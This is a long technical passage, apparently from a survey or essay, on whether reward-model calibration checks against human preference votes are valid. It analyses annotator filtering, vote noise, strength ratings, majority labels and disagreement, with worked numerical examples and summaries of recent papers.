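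In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) followed nearly the same procedure for the successor dataset, which has 40,476 samples. They removed every sample that any annotator had marked "neither response is valid". For each remaining sample, they kept only the three most similar marks, and they removed the sample if those still differed by more than two points. They released samples with an average mark of zero but did not train on them. They acknowledge that the reported kappa of 0.890 measures agreement after filtering had removed much of the disagreement.

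This filter can turn a divided vote into a unanimous one. If five annotators mark a pair −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the three most similar marks are the first three. All of them favour the first response, which only three of the five annotators preferred. The table shows the effect when 70% of annotators prefer response A and everyone marks their favourite as "better", a score of 2 or −2:

| Annotators per pair | Pairs that survive the filter | Surviving pairs that favour A |
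|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 93% |
| 4 | 74% | 89% |
| 5 | 100% | 84% |

A model that correctly predicts 0.7 would look underconfident by between 0.14 and 0.23. Correcting for the noise floor does not help, because the three surviving votes are always unanimous, so v(1−v) is zero and the correction subtracts nothing. With five annotators, the correct prediction would get a "corrected" error of 0.155 instead of zero.

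Collapsing the votes into a majority label has a similar effect. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes this practice as typical of alignment datasets. With five annotators and a true share of 0.7, the majority favours A 84% of the time (last row of the table). A developer can avoid both problems by setting aside the raw votes for the check before any filtering, even if the training data are filtered.

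### Would the same person vote the same way again?

Votes can also vary because people change their minds. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studies whether people prefer responses that draw on an AI system's memory of them. Participants compared pairs of responses to their own past queries, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called their preferred response "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better".

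The sample is too small to establish the difference between strong and slight preferences. The gap is 15 percentage points, and its standard error would be about 11 even if all 75 comparisons were independent. They are not, because they came from only ten people. But an overall match rate near two thirds suggests that a good part of the variation in votes comes from within individuals. If a person chooses their usual favourite with probability s each time and ties are ignored, their two choices match with probability s² + (1−s)², so a match rate of 68% corresponds to s = 0.8.

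A calibration check is still valid when votes are unreliable, but the unreliability affects what a vote share means. A share of 0.8 could come from a population in which 80% of people always choose A, or from one in which everyone chooses A on 80% of occasions. The correct prediction is 0.8 in both cases. Having the same people repeat the comparisons would distinguish the two, because their votes would match 100% of the time in the first population and 68% of the time in the second.

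The second vote in the noise correction, however, has to come from a different annotator. In the first population, the same person would vote the same way twice, so a correct prediction of 0.8 would get an average "corrected" error of 0.16 instead of zero.

Because slight preferences were less consistent, the study built and tested its reward model only on pairs with a "much better" verdict. That left 291 of the 673 judgments that favoured one response. This gives a clearer measure of accuracy, but it removes the close pairs, on which a calibrated model should predict shares near one half.

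### Votes that may not express a preference

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that researchers have to establish that votes express preferences at all before asking how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, beginning with the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Converse called such answers non-attitudes, which people give to be cooperative, without holding an opinion.

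The paper distinguishes non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. A response may express a preference that the annotator constructed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant, and that changes with the wording or context. It may be a measurement artifact, for instance because the annotator misread the task. Or it may express a genuine preference, which should stay fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

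Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people gave ratings up to 100. In PRISM, which collects ratings of AI responses, one annotator rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers examined 44 cases in which an annotator's ratings of identical content differed by at least 15 points and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

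The more consistent half of annotators in PluriHarms rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the ratings in one direction rather than adding random noise that averages out. Part of this difference may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

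The evidence does not show how common non-attitudes are among the votes used to train reward models. The 44 PRISM cases were all selected for being inconsistent, so 25 of 44 is a fraction of the inconsistencies, not of all ratings. The data are also ratings of single items, and a person whose ratings drift by 20 points may still prefer the same response when comparing two side by side. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many comparisons between responses of clearly different quality probably reflect stable preferences.

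Defenders of calibration checks can reply that a check tests predictions of votes, whatever the votes express. If nobody has a preference between two responses and their order is random, the votes split evenly and the correct prediction is 0.5. A model that predicts 0.9 for such pairs rightly fails the check. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that someone who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be measured, and that training on it can be defensible.

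One objection to this reading is that it does not separate weak preferences from votes that follow features a model should not learn. Randomising the order of the responses balances out a habit of favouring whichever comes second, but not a habit of favouring the longer response without reading it. If that habit produces a vote share of 0.7, a reward model that has learned to reward length will predict 0.7 and pass. The check would correctly show that the model predicts the votes, but not whether the longer response is better.

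A developer can use the check to address part of this dispute by collecting some of the held-out votes on another day or with differently worded instructions. If the observed shares stay the same, they are less likely to depend on the occasion or the wording. If they change, the difference shows how much of the model's apparent error comes from how the question was asked. Neither variation would reveal that annotators consistently interpret "helpful" in a way the developer did not intend. To detect that, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators or testing statistically whether different groups apply the criteria differently.

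## Whether score gaps track preference strength

A large score gap could mean that annotators feel strongly, that the same annotator would choose the same way again, or that many annotators agree. These often go together, but they don't have to, as four invented pairs show:

| Difference between the responses | Typical feeling | Same choice if asked again | Vote share | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
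| One has a typo | Slight | Nearly always | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| One recommends a dangerous dose | Strong | Nearly always | 0.95 | 2.9 |
| Two jokes that appeal to opposite tastes | Strong | Nearly always | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two near-identical paraphrases | Slight | About half the time | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows the score gap that a perfectly calibrated reward model would assign. This gap depends only on the vote share, so the typo gets the same gap as the dangerous dose. A reward model can therefore predict every vote share correctly while its score gaps fail to track preference strength.

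### Why votes cannot separate the gap from the noise

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the problem with a model close to Thurstone's. An annotator's impression of a response is its true reward r plus a random error, multiplied by a noise scale q that can differ between prompts. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, the chance that A makes the better impression is

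P(A over B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q).

A score gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 gives a 0.73 probability that the higher-scored response is preferred, and so does a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of that probability more precise but doesn't separate the gap from the noise. The noise can come from inconsistency in each person's choices or from differences between people. The same ambiguity applies to reward models that predict a variance as well as a score when each prompt has only one pair.

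Goodness-of-fit tests such as Mosteller's don't detect differences in noise scale between prompts either. If all pairs on a prompt share the same noise scale q, dividing the true rewards by q gives scores that satisfy the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The reward model can then pass both the calibration check and the goodness-of-fit test on every prompt, even though a score gap of 1 represents different preference strengths on different prompts.

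A calibrated reward model can still understate the strength of a preference, which could affect reinforcement learning. Suppose the true gap is 1 on a coding prompt with a noise scale of 1, and 2 on a medical prompt with a noise scale of 2. A calibrated reward model assigns a gap of 1 to both, the ratio of the true gap to the noise scale. With a KL penalty coefficient of λ = 1, training on these scores multiplies the odds of the better response by 2.7 on both prompts. Training on the true gaps would multiply the odds by 7.4 on the medical prompt.

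### Measuring noise with a known margin

A vote shows whether the difference between two impressions is above zero. Suppose annotators could also report whether it is above 1, in units of true reward. They would say yes with probability σ((gap − 1) / q), where q is the noise scale. This probability is 0.50 for a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1, and 0.62 for a gap of 2 with a noise scale of 2, so the second question distinguishes two cases that votes alone cannot. The log-odds of a yes to the two questions differ by exactly 1/q, so the noise scale can be calculated from that difference.

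Khorasani and colleagues work out when this is possible for a whole set of comparisons. Each comparison has a known margin c, the lead in true reward that its strength rating stands for, and a comparison score

t = (gap − c) / q.

Take three responses to one prompt, compared as A with B, B with C, and A with C. The gap from A to C is the sum of the other two, so the gaps cancel in the following combination:

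t(AB) + t(BC) − t(AC) = −(c(AB) + c(BC) − c(AC)) / q.

If the margins don't also cancel, this equation gives q. For example, suppose the gaps are 2, 2 and 4, the noise scale is 2, and every margin is 1. The comparison scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the left side is −0.5. The margins combine to 1, so q must be 2.

If the margin between A and C is 2 instead, the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and both sides of the equation are zero. A noise scale of 1 with gaps of 1.5, 1.5 and 3 would produce the same three scores, so the noise scale is no longer identifiable. In general, identification fails exactly when each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses being compared. Ratings that add up neatly, with two steps of "slightly better" making one "better", therefore carry no information about the noise.

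Comparisons without a closed loop always fail the condition. In Khorasani and colleagues' training data, none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts met it, and only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts did. In 11 of those 12, the same pair appeared with two different strengths. Even when the condition is met, the theorem assumes that the comparison scores are known, but a dataset contains only labels.

Khorasani and colleagues train one small network to predict a scale from features of the prompt. In one experiment judged by a reward model, a language model trained with this scale beat a DPO-trained model on 65.3% of 800 prompts, compared with 56.6% when the scale was the same for every prompt. The gain suggests that varying the scale by prompt is useful, but Khorasani and colleagues don't claim that the network recovers annotation noise. They prove that differences in how much response lengths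 vary can alone change the fitted scale, unless the method corrects for length.

### Cutpoints for ratings such as "slightly better"

Nobody knows in advance what margin an annotator's label stands for. An ordinal model estimates this from the data by dividing the line of possible differences between two impressions into intervals, one for each label, separated by cutpoints. The chance of a rating above a cutpoint ζ is σ((gap − ζ) / q).

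Suppose "slightly better" covers differences from 0 to 1, "better" covers 1 to 3, and "much better" covers everything above 3, with the same cutpoints in the other direction. The two cases that votes could not separate then produce different ratings (in rounded percentages):

| Rating | Gap 1, noise scale 1 | Gap 2, noise scale 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 12% | 38% |
| A better | 38% | 24% |
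| A slightly better | 23% | 11% |
| B slightly better | 15% | 9% |
| B better | 10% | 11% |
| B much better | 2% | 8% |

In both columns 73% prefer A, but "much better" is three times as common in the second. This comparison is valid only if the cutpoints are the same on both prompts. If annotators say "much better" more readily about medical answers than about code, the ratings look the same as if the medical prompt had a larger gap and more noise. For example, a gap of 1 with a noise scale of 1 and cutpoints at 0.5 and 1.5 would produce exactly the second column.

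In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models this way, fixing the noise scale at 1 and learning the scores and cutpoints together. They prove that if every training example falls in its correct interval, multiplying all scores and cutpoints by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. The scores can then grow without limit, much as they can when a Bradley-Terry model is trained on one vote per pair. To prevent this, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues penalise large cutpoints, so the size of the score gaps depends partly on the penalty.

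When the paper's model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the wrong response 0.5 higher on average, compared with 3.8 for a standard Bradley-Terry model. The paper treats this as better calibration, but a penalty that shrinks every gap also shrinks the gaps on wrongly ranked pairs. Showing better calibration would require comparing the predicted probabilities with vote shares.

### How training on strength changes the meaning of a gap

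Other methods add strength ratings to the Bradley-Terry loss without modelling how annotators choose them. Each can make a calibration check misleading.

A margin loss subtracts a margin from the chosen response's score lead before applying the logistic function, so the same loss requires a larger lead. If 70% of annotators prefer A and every vote has a margin of 1, the loss is lowest at a score gap of 1.43, compared with 0.85 without the margin. Applying the logistic function to 1.43 predicts that 81% prefer A, so the model looks overconfident even though it has minimised its loss.

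A scaled loss multiplies the loss on each vote by the strength of the preference, for example 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better". Suppose 70 annotators find A slightly better and 30 find B much better. The votes for A then have a total weight of 70 and the votes for B 90, so the model that minimizes the loss scores B higher. This ranking would fail a check against vote shares, but it follows from the developer's choice to give stronger preferences more weight.

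On HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that the scaled loss worked better than the margin loss or the ordinary loss. It reached 92.7 on RewardBench, against 91.5 for the ordinary loss. Because RewardBench measures accuracy, this result shows that strength ratings can improve the ranking, but it doesn't show that the score gaps measure strength.

Afsharrad and colleagues tested more directly whether score gaps contain information about preference strength. They froze the scores of three reward models trained with margin, scaled or soft-label losses (a soft label replaces each vote with a probability such as 0.85), then fitted cutpoints. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, these models predicted the rating to within one level on a seven-level scale 37% to 49% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the model that learned scores and cutpoints together.

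The frozen models did little better than a uniformly random guess, which would be within one level 29% to 43% of the time, depending on the true rating. But these low figures may be due more to the cutpoints than to the gaps, because the cutpoints were fitted on the same pairs used to train the reward models, where gaps are often inflated. The margin model was within one level 78% of the time on those pairs, against 49% on new pairs. Fitting the cutpoints on held-out pairs would be a fairer test. The comparison also lacked an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, so it doesn't show how well gaps learned from votes alone track preference strength.

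### An audit of HelpSteer3

If strong ratings reflect clear differences between responses, they should predict that another annotator will choose the same way. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on part of HelpSteer3. They set aside one annotator's judgment at a time, kept the cases in which all the remaining annotators preferred the same response, and averaged those annotators' ratings on the scale from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). They then checked whether the held-out annotator agreed:

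| Average rating by the others | Held-out votes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

Across the 7,165 votes, agreement was 3.65 percentage points higher for the strongest ratings than for the weakest, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 4.3. Requiring the other annotators to be unanimous leaves out many cases in which annotators disagree, which limits what this result shows. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the 100% figures don't imply universal agreement in HelpSteer3. They don't claim that the steps between ratings are equal or that ratings are calibrated as probabilities, and they note that the result can't separate a larger gap from less noise.

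A more serious problem is that the HelpSteer3 filter drops a pair if its three most similar ratings span more than two points. The individual ratings in the audit contain no zeros. If two annotators both rate A at 2, a third who prefers B must give −1 or lower, so the ratings span at least three points and the filter removes the pair. The same happens whenever either of the first two ratings is above 1. A pair with a dissenter can survive only if its ratings are 1, 1 and −1, or −1, −1 and 1.

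The filter therefore guarantees 100% agreement in the two stronger groups, whatever annotators think. The counts in the audit fit this explanation. If each of the 2,467 pairs has three ratings, a unanimous pair contributes three held-out votes and a divided pair contributes only the dissenter's. The 7,165 votes in total then imply 118 divided pairs, which matches the 3.65% disagreement rate in the weakest group. To show whether strong ratings predict agreement, the audit would have to use the ratings from before filtering.

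### The Pearson distance correlation

Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure of strength that ignores both the ranking and the overall scale. The Pearson distance correlation (PDC) compares the sizes of the true gaps with the sizes of the predicted ones:

PDC = correlation between |u(X) − u(X′)| and |û(X) − û(X′)|,

where u is the true reward, û is the learned one, and X and X′ are randomly drawn items. A value of 1 means that the predicted sizes rise in a straight line with the true ones, and 0 means that there is no linear relation between them.

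Suppose the true gaps on three pairs are 1, 2 and 3. Predictions of 2, 4 and 6 have a PDC of 1, although a calibration check would show that they are overconfident. Predictions of −1, −2 and −3 also have a PDC of 1, although every pair is in the wrong order. Predictions of 2, 3 and 1 have the right order on every pair but a PDC of −0.5. PDC is therefore useful only together with accuracy, and it does not replace a calibration check.

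Nobody knows the true rewards of real responses, which is the main obstacle to testing whether score gaps track preference strength. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training a reference Bradley-Terry model on a large dataset and treating its scores as the truth when evaluating models trained on less data. This can show whether a method learns the same gaps from fewer votes. But the reference model's gaps are also divided by the noise scale, so if noise differs between prompts, a high PDC against it would not show that the evaluated model's gaps track preference strength.

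### Learning from agreement, stated strength and response time

ResponseRank, the training method Kaufmann and colleagues introduce alongside the PDC, uses only the order of a strength signal, such as response time, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. One annotator's fast choice may take as long as another's slow one, so the method compares response times only within groups, for example among a single annotator's choices.

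Suppose an annotator made two choices and the first was faster. Let s₁ and s₂ be the score gaps in favour of the responses they chose. The method treats the two comparisons as items in a ranking, with an artificial third item that has a score of zero in last place. Under the Plackett-Luce model, the probability of this ranking is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1).

Training raises this probability, which pushes both gaps above zero and the first gap above the second. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

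Kaufmann and colleagues first tested it on simulated choices, where the true rewards are known. Each model learned from 50 comparisons, and the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. The table gives the average PDC over 100 datasets for three ways of generating choices and response times:

| Simulation | Bradley-Terry | ResponseRank | ResponseRank without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random error | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
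| Random choices and times | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Drift-diffusion | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.33 |

In a drift-diffusion model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. Bradley-Terry captured a good deal about preference strength from votes alone, even with one vote per pair, because the network had to fit many related items with a single scoring function. Response times added information when the method compared them within groups, but comparing them across annotators made the score gaps track preference strength less well than using no response times.

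They then trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotations per pair, and tested them on RewardBench 2. The Bradley-Terry model, trained on one annotator's choice for each pair, scored 52.6. Adding agreement between the four annotators raised the score by 3.0 points to 55.6. Adding the annotator's own rating of the preference as slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Adding response time lowered it to 47.2, about the same as adding a random signal.

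Several features of the data may explain why stated strength and response time did poorly. Stated strength had only two levels, and a third of the comparisons had no partner at the other level to rank against. MultiPref annotators had to answer further questions and justify their choices, so the recorded time covered much more than the decision. For a typical annotator, response time correlated at 0.47 with text length but only −0.08 with agreement.

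The agreement signal combines two of the meanings of a large gap. It counts a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, subtracts the votes for the other response and divides by four. Four slight preferences for A score 0.5, and so do three clear preferences for A with one clear preference for B. The signal also uses three more annotators per pair than the baseline did. But using the same agreement scores as soft labels in an ordinary Bradley-Terry loss raised accuracy by only half a point, so the extra annotations alone don't explain the gain. These tests measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether the gaps match how strongly people feel.

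### Plotting score gaps against strength ratings

To check whether score gaps track preference strength, a developer can use held-out strength ratings collected before any filtering. The ratings should come from annotators who each judged many pairs, because one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better". For each annotator and each domain, such as coding or medicine, the developer groups the pairs by score gap and plots how often each rating occurs in each group. An ordinary calibration check on the same pairs shows whether the gaps also predict the votes.

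The plot has to separate the strength of preferences from their direction. Wider score gaps produce more votes for the higher-scoring response, so the average signed rating rises with the gap even if preferences get no stronger. The developer therefore looks separately at votes for and against the higher-scoring response. With a noise scale of 1 and the cutpoints from the earlier example, "much better" should make up 9% of the votes for a response when the gap is 0 and 31% when it leads by 2. Among votes for the other response, the share should fall from 9% to 6%, because those voters should have weaker preferences.

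Departures from this pattern point to different faults:

| Pattern in the ratings | Vote shares | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger with wider gaps, similarly in every domain | Calibrated | Gaps track both agreement and strength |
| Stronger with wider gaps, at a different rate in each domain | Calibrated | The noise scale or the use of labels differs between domains |
| No stronger with wider gaps | Calibrated | Gaps reflect agreement only |
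| Dissenters choose "much better" often | Calibrated | Groups with opposed tastes |
| Level off at wide gaps | Overconfident there | The widest gaps are too wide |

The second, third and fourth rows indicate misspecification that a calibration check alone would miss. In each, score gaps correctly predict votes, but the same gap doesn't consistently correspond to the same strength of preference. Ratings that level off while the votes remain calibrated are less worrying, because annotators can't rate above the top label.

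To test whether a difference between domains is more than chance, the developer can fit each annotator's cutpoints on half of the held-out prompts and predict the ratings on the other half. If separate cutpoints for each domain predict clearly better than shared ones, the same score gap doesn't correspond to the same preference strength in every domain. The developer needs more data, such as repeat comparisons by the same annotators, to find out whether noise or labelling habits are responsible.

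Few public datasets can support the full check. HelpSteer3 has three levels of preference strength, but its filter removed most of the strong disagreement between annotators. MultiPref identifies its 227 annotators and has an average of about 184 judgments from each, but roughly a quarter are ties and the rest are marked only as slight or clear preferences. Splitting these judgments by domain and score gap would leave most annotators with only a handful of ratings for each combination, so a developer would probably have to collect new ratings.

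## Whether the check reveals disagreement between annotators

If 70% of annotators prefer A to B, a calibrated reward model predicts 0.7. A model that predicts 0.95 for such pairs understates the disagreement, and a check against individual held-out votes will reveal this. The check won't reveal it if the developer has already replaced the votes with majority labels. Even a correct prediction of 0.7 doesn't show whether 30% of annotators firmly prefer B or everyone is somewhat unsure.

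### How majority labels inflate agreement

A model that fits majority labels perfectly predicts how often a panel's majority picks A, which exceeds A's vote share whenever most people prefer A:

| True vote share | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 1.00 |

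A larger panel gives a better estimate of the vote share, but its majority label is a worse target for training a model to predict that share. If the developer both trains and checks the model on majority labels from panels of five, its prediction of 0.84 matches and the model passes. Checking it against individual votes would show that it is overconfident by 0.14.

Majority labels from a panel of five roughly double the score gaps, from 0.41 to 0.77 for a share of 0.6, from 0.85 to 1.64 for 0.7, and from 2.20 to 4.75 for 0.9. Temperature scaling or a tuned λ mostly removes this kind of error, so majority labels from panels of one size may do little harm in reinforcement learning. Panels of mixed size are worse because the increase depends on the size of the panel. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, and a panel of three multiplies the gaps by about 1.5 instead of 2.

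Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, trained Bradley-Terry models on vote shares and on majority labels from the same data, then computed Brier scores on the human votes in Preference Proxy Evaluations. With 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref, the score was 0.236 for vote shares and 0.295 for majority labels. With HelpSteer3, it was 0.267 and 0.285. Three of these four models scored worse than predicting 0.5 for every pair, which would score 0.25, although all four ranked between 57% and 61% of pairs correctly.

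On RewardBench, the MultiPref model trained on majority labels had the better Brier score, 0.194 against 0.209. It was also more accurate there, and one designated response is always labelled as better in RewardBench, so high confidence raises the Brier score less.

### A perfect predictor that looks miscalibrated

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) reasonably requires that a classifier count as perfectly calibrated if it predicts exactly how people's judgments divide. Yet such a classifier appears miscalibrated when measured against majority labels. Its top prediction always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 100%, but its confidence is lower wherever people disagree. It could reach an ECE of zero only by overstating how much people agree.

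They demonstrated this on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An oracle that predicted the observed share of votes for each label had an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a trained classifier that matched the majority only 74% of the time, had an ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the oracle. The oracle's penalty is larger here than it would be on typical data, because the items came from older datasets and at most three of the five original annotators had agreed on each. The penalty could still be substantial on preference data. In the Reddit TL;DR comparisons of summaries, the majority holds 84% of the votes on average, so an oracle could have an ECE of up to 0.16.

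Baan and colleagues propose comparing predictions with vote shares item by item. For a choice between two responses, their main measure, DistCE, is the distance |q − v| between the predicted share q and the observed share v. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03 but its average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling produced fewer very bad predictions, but also fewer nearly exact ones.

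To see what a good result would look like, Baan and colleagues built two artificial classifiers, each from a random 20 of the 100 votes on every item. The two classifiers' error distributions were almost identical, and both were very different from RoBERTa's, with or without temperature scaling.

However, DistCE needs many votes per item. Baan and colleagues call it a proper scoring rule, but it isn't one when computed from only a few votes. For example, if 70% of annotators would prefer the first response and each pair gets one vote, the expected distance is smallest when the model predicts 1, not 0.7. The squared error with the noise correction is safer for preference data, which typically has four or five votes per pair.

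The objection is to the majority label, not to calibration itself. An oracle that predicts 0.7 agrees with 70% of individual votes and passes an ordinary reliability check against those votes.

### What annotators disagree about

Collapsing votes would matter less if dissenting votes were mostly mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined that assumption in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Their disagreement rates, 39% for MultiPref and 24% for HelpSteer2, leave out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. Three of the researchers then worked out the reasons for 50 diverging pairs from each dataset, allowing several reasons per pair:

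| Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
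| Factual errors or broken output | 14% | 24% |

For one prompt, about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one response had 356 words and the other had 53. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotation error.

The evidence that length causes disagreement is suggestive. The researchers inferred the reasons for disagreement by reading the responses rather than asking the annotators, and agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59). They also coded only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Many pairs on which annotators agree probably differ in length too, so the researchers would need a comparison group to show that length is a cause.

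### Whether reward models separate divided pairs from agreed ones

Zhang and colleagues next trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on each dataset, once on majority labels and once on every annotator's vote, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. They recorded each model's average confidence in whichever response it scored higher. "Agreed preference" means that nobody chose the response the majority rejected, and "agreed tie" means that most annotators called the pair a tie:

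| Bradley-Terry model | Agreed preference | Agreed tie |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, majority labels | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| MultiPref, all votes | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| HelpSteer2, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| HelpSteer2, all votes | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Skywork 27B, tested on MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Training on all votes lowered confidence, as expected if majority labels inflate it. But whichever labels they trained on, Zhang and colleagues found that the gaps on diverging pairs were much like those on agreed preferences. A model trained on aggregated labels to predict HelpSteer2's quality grades directly had an average gap of 1.57 for agreed preferences, 0.86 for agreed ties and 1.22 for diverging pairs. For the diverging pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, the average was 1.34.

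They also measured how well a narrow gap identifies a strongly diverging pair, using the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen diverging pair has a narrower gap than a randomly chosen other pair. Random guessing would score 0.5, and the Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

Models that predict a distribution of rewards did better at detecting disagreement. One gives each response a mean and a variance, and flags pairs whose means are close relative to their spreads. It scored 0.615 on MultiPref, against 0.458 for Bradley-Terry on majority labels, with about the same accuracy. Another predicts how annotators' grades from 1 to 5 will be distributed, and flags responses likely to get both 1s and 5s. It scored 0.648 on HelpSteer2, against 0.489 for Bradley-Terry on all votes, but accuracy fell by two points.

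The distributional models learned from additional information in ties, strength ratings or grades, and a setting in the mean-and-variance model's flagging rule was tuned on 500 further examples. A simpler mean-and-variance model that ignored ties and strength reached only 0.549 and 0.573, with much lower accuracy. Any single score would also struggle to achieve a high AUROC if agreed ties count among the other pairs, because even a perfectly calibrated Bradley-Terry model would give a tie and an even split the same gap of zero.

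### How much separation a perfect predictor would show

Sorting pairs by a handful of votes sorts them partly by chance. Suppose every pair has a true share of 0.75 and four annotators vote on each. By chance, they will be unanimous on 32% of pairs and divided on the other 68%. A perfect predictor gives 0.75 to every pair, so its predictions don't differ between the unanimous and divided groups, and someone who sorted the pairs this way would conclude that it fails to capture disagreement.

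How much separation to expect depends on how much the true shares vary. The table gives the results for a predictor that knows every true share, with four votes per pair and no ties:

| True shares | Average confidence, unanimous pairs | Average confidence, divided pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Clustered around one half | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.80 |

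The middle row uses a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 2. Two annotators' votes would have a kappa of 0.20 in that row and 0.33 in the last row. Zhang and colleagues report 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2. Their values come from graded labels, so the match is loose, but it suggests that a perfect predictor would reach an AUROC of about 0.75 to 0.8 if the task were only to separate unanimous from divided pairs. Chance is therefore a reason not to expect an AUROC near 1, but it doesn't explain scores below 0.5.

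A developer can avoid the selection problem by sorting pairs by the model's prediction and looking at the votes afterwards, which is what a calibration check does. With two votes per pair from different annotators, each bin then yields a second number, the rate at which the two disagree. If the bin is calibrated at q, this rate should be

disagreement = 2q(1 − q) − 2 × (variance of the true shares in the bin).

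Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for every pair of responses, but the true share of annotators who prefer the first response is 0.9 for half the pairs and 0.5 for the other half. Two randomly chosen annotators would then disagree about a pair at an average rate of 0.34, instead of the 0.42 expected if every true share were 0.7. This difference implies that the true shares have a standard deviation of 0.2.

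Disagreement between annotators is easier to detect when each item has more votes. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 500 response pairs and 25 quality ratings for each of 750 single responses. The pairs came from 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time, with ten pairs per prompt. The researchers compared the average human judgments with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four AI judges. Correlations were clearly lower on the items where annotators disagreed most, and also on responses of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues describe the models as less well calibrated in both cases.

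A drop in correlation on contested pairs is weaker evidence than it looks, because these pairs differ less in average rating. Suppose a model's score equals the average human rating plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2, the correlation is 0.89, but on a subset where their standard deviation is 0.5, it is 0.45, even though the model is equally accurate on both. Comparing predicted with observed vote shares on the 500 pairs would be a better test, since with 25 votes per pair, sampling noise adds only about 0.01 to the mean squared error.

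### When one score merges several groups

A reward model can also predict every vote share correctly and still serve one group badly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study hidden context, which is anything that influences the votes but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

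In an invented example, 80% of users prefer the other content by 1 unit, and 20% prefer the information about the grant by 10 units. Mentioning the grant is better on average, by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But a calibrated reward model predicts that 80% will prefer the other content, ranks that content first and passes the check.

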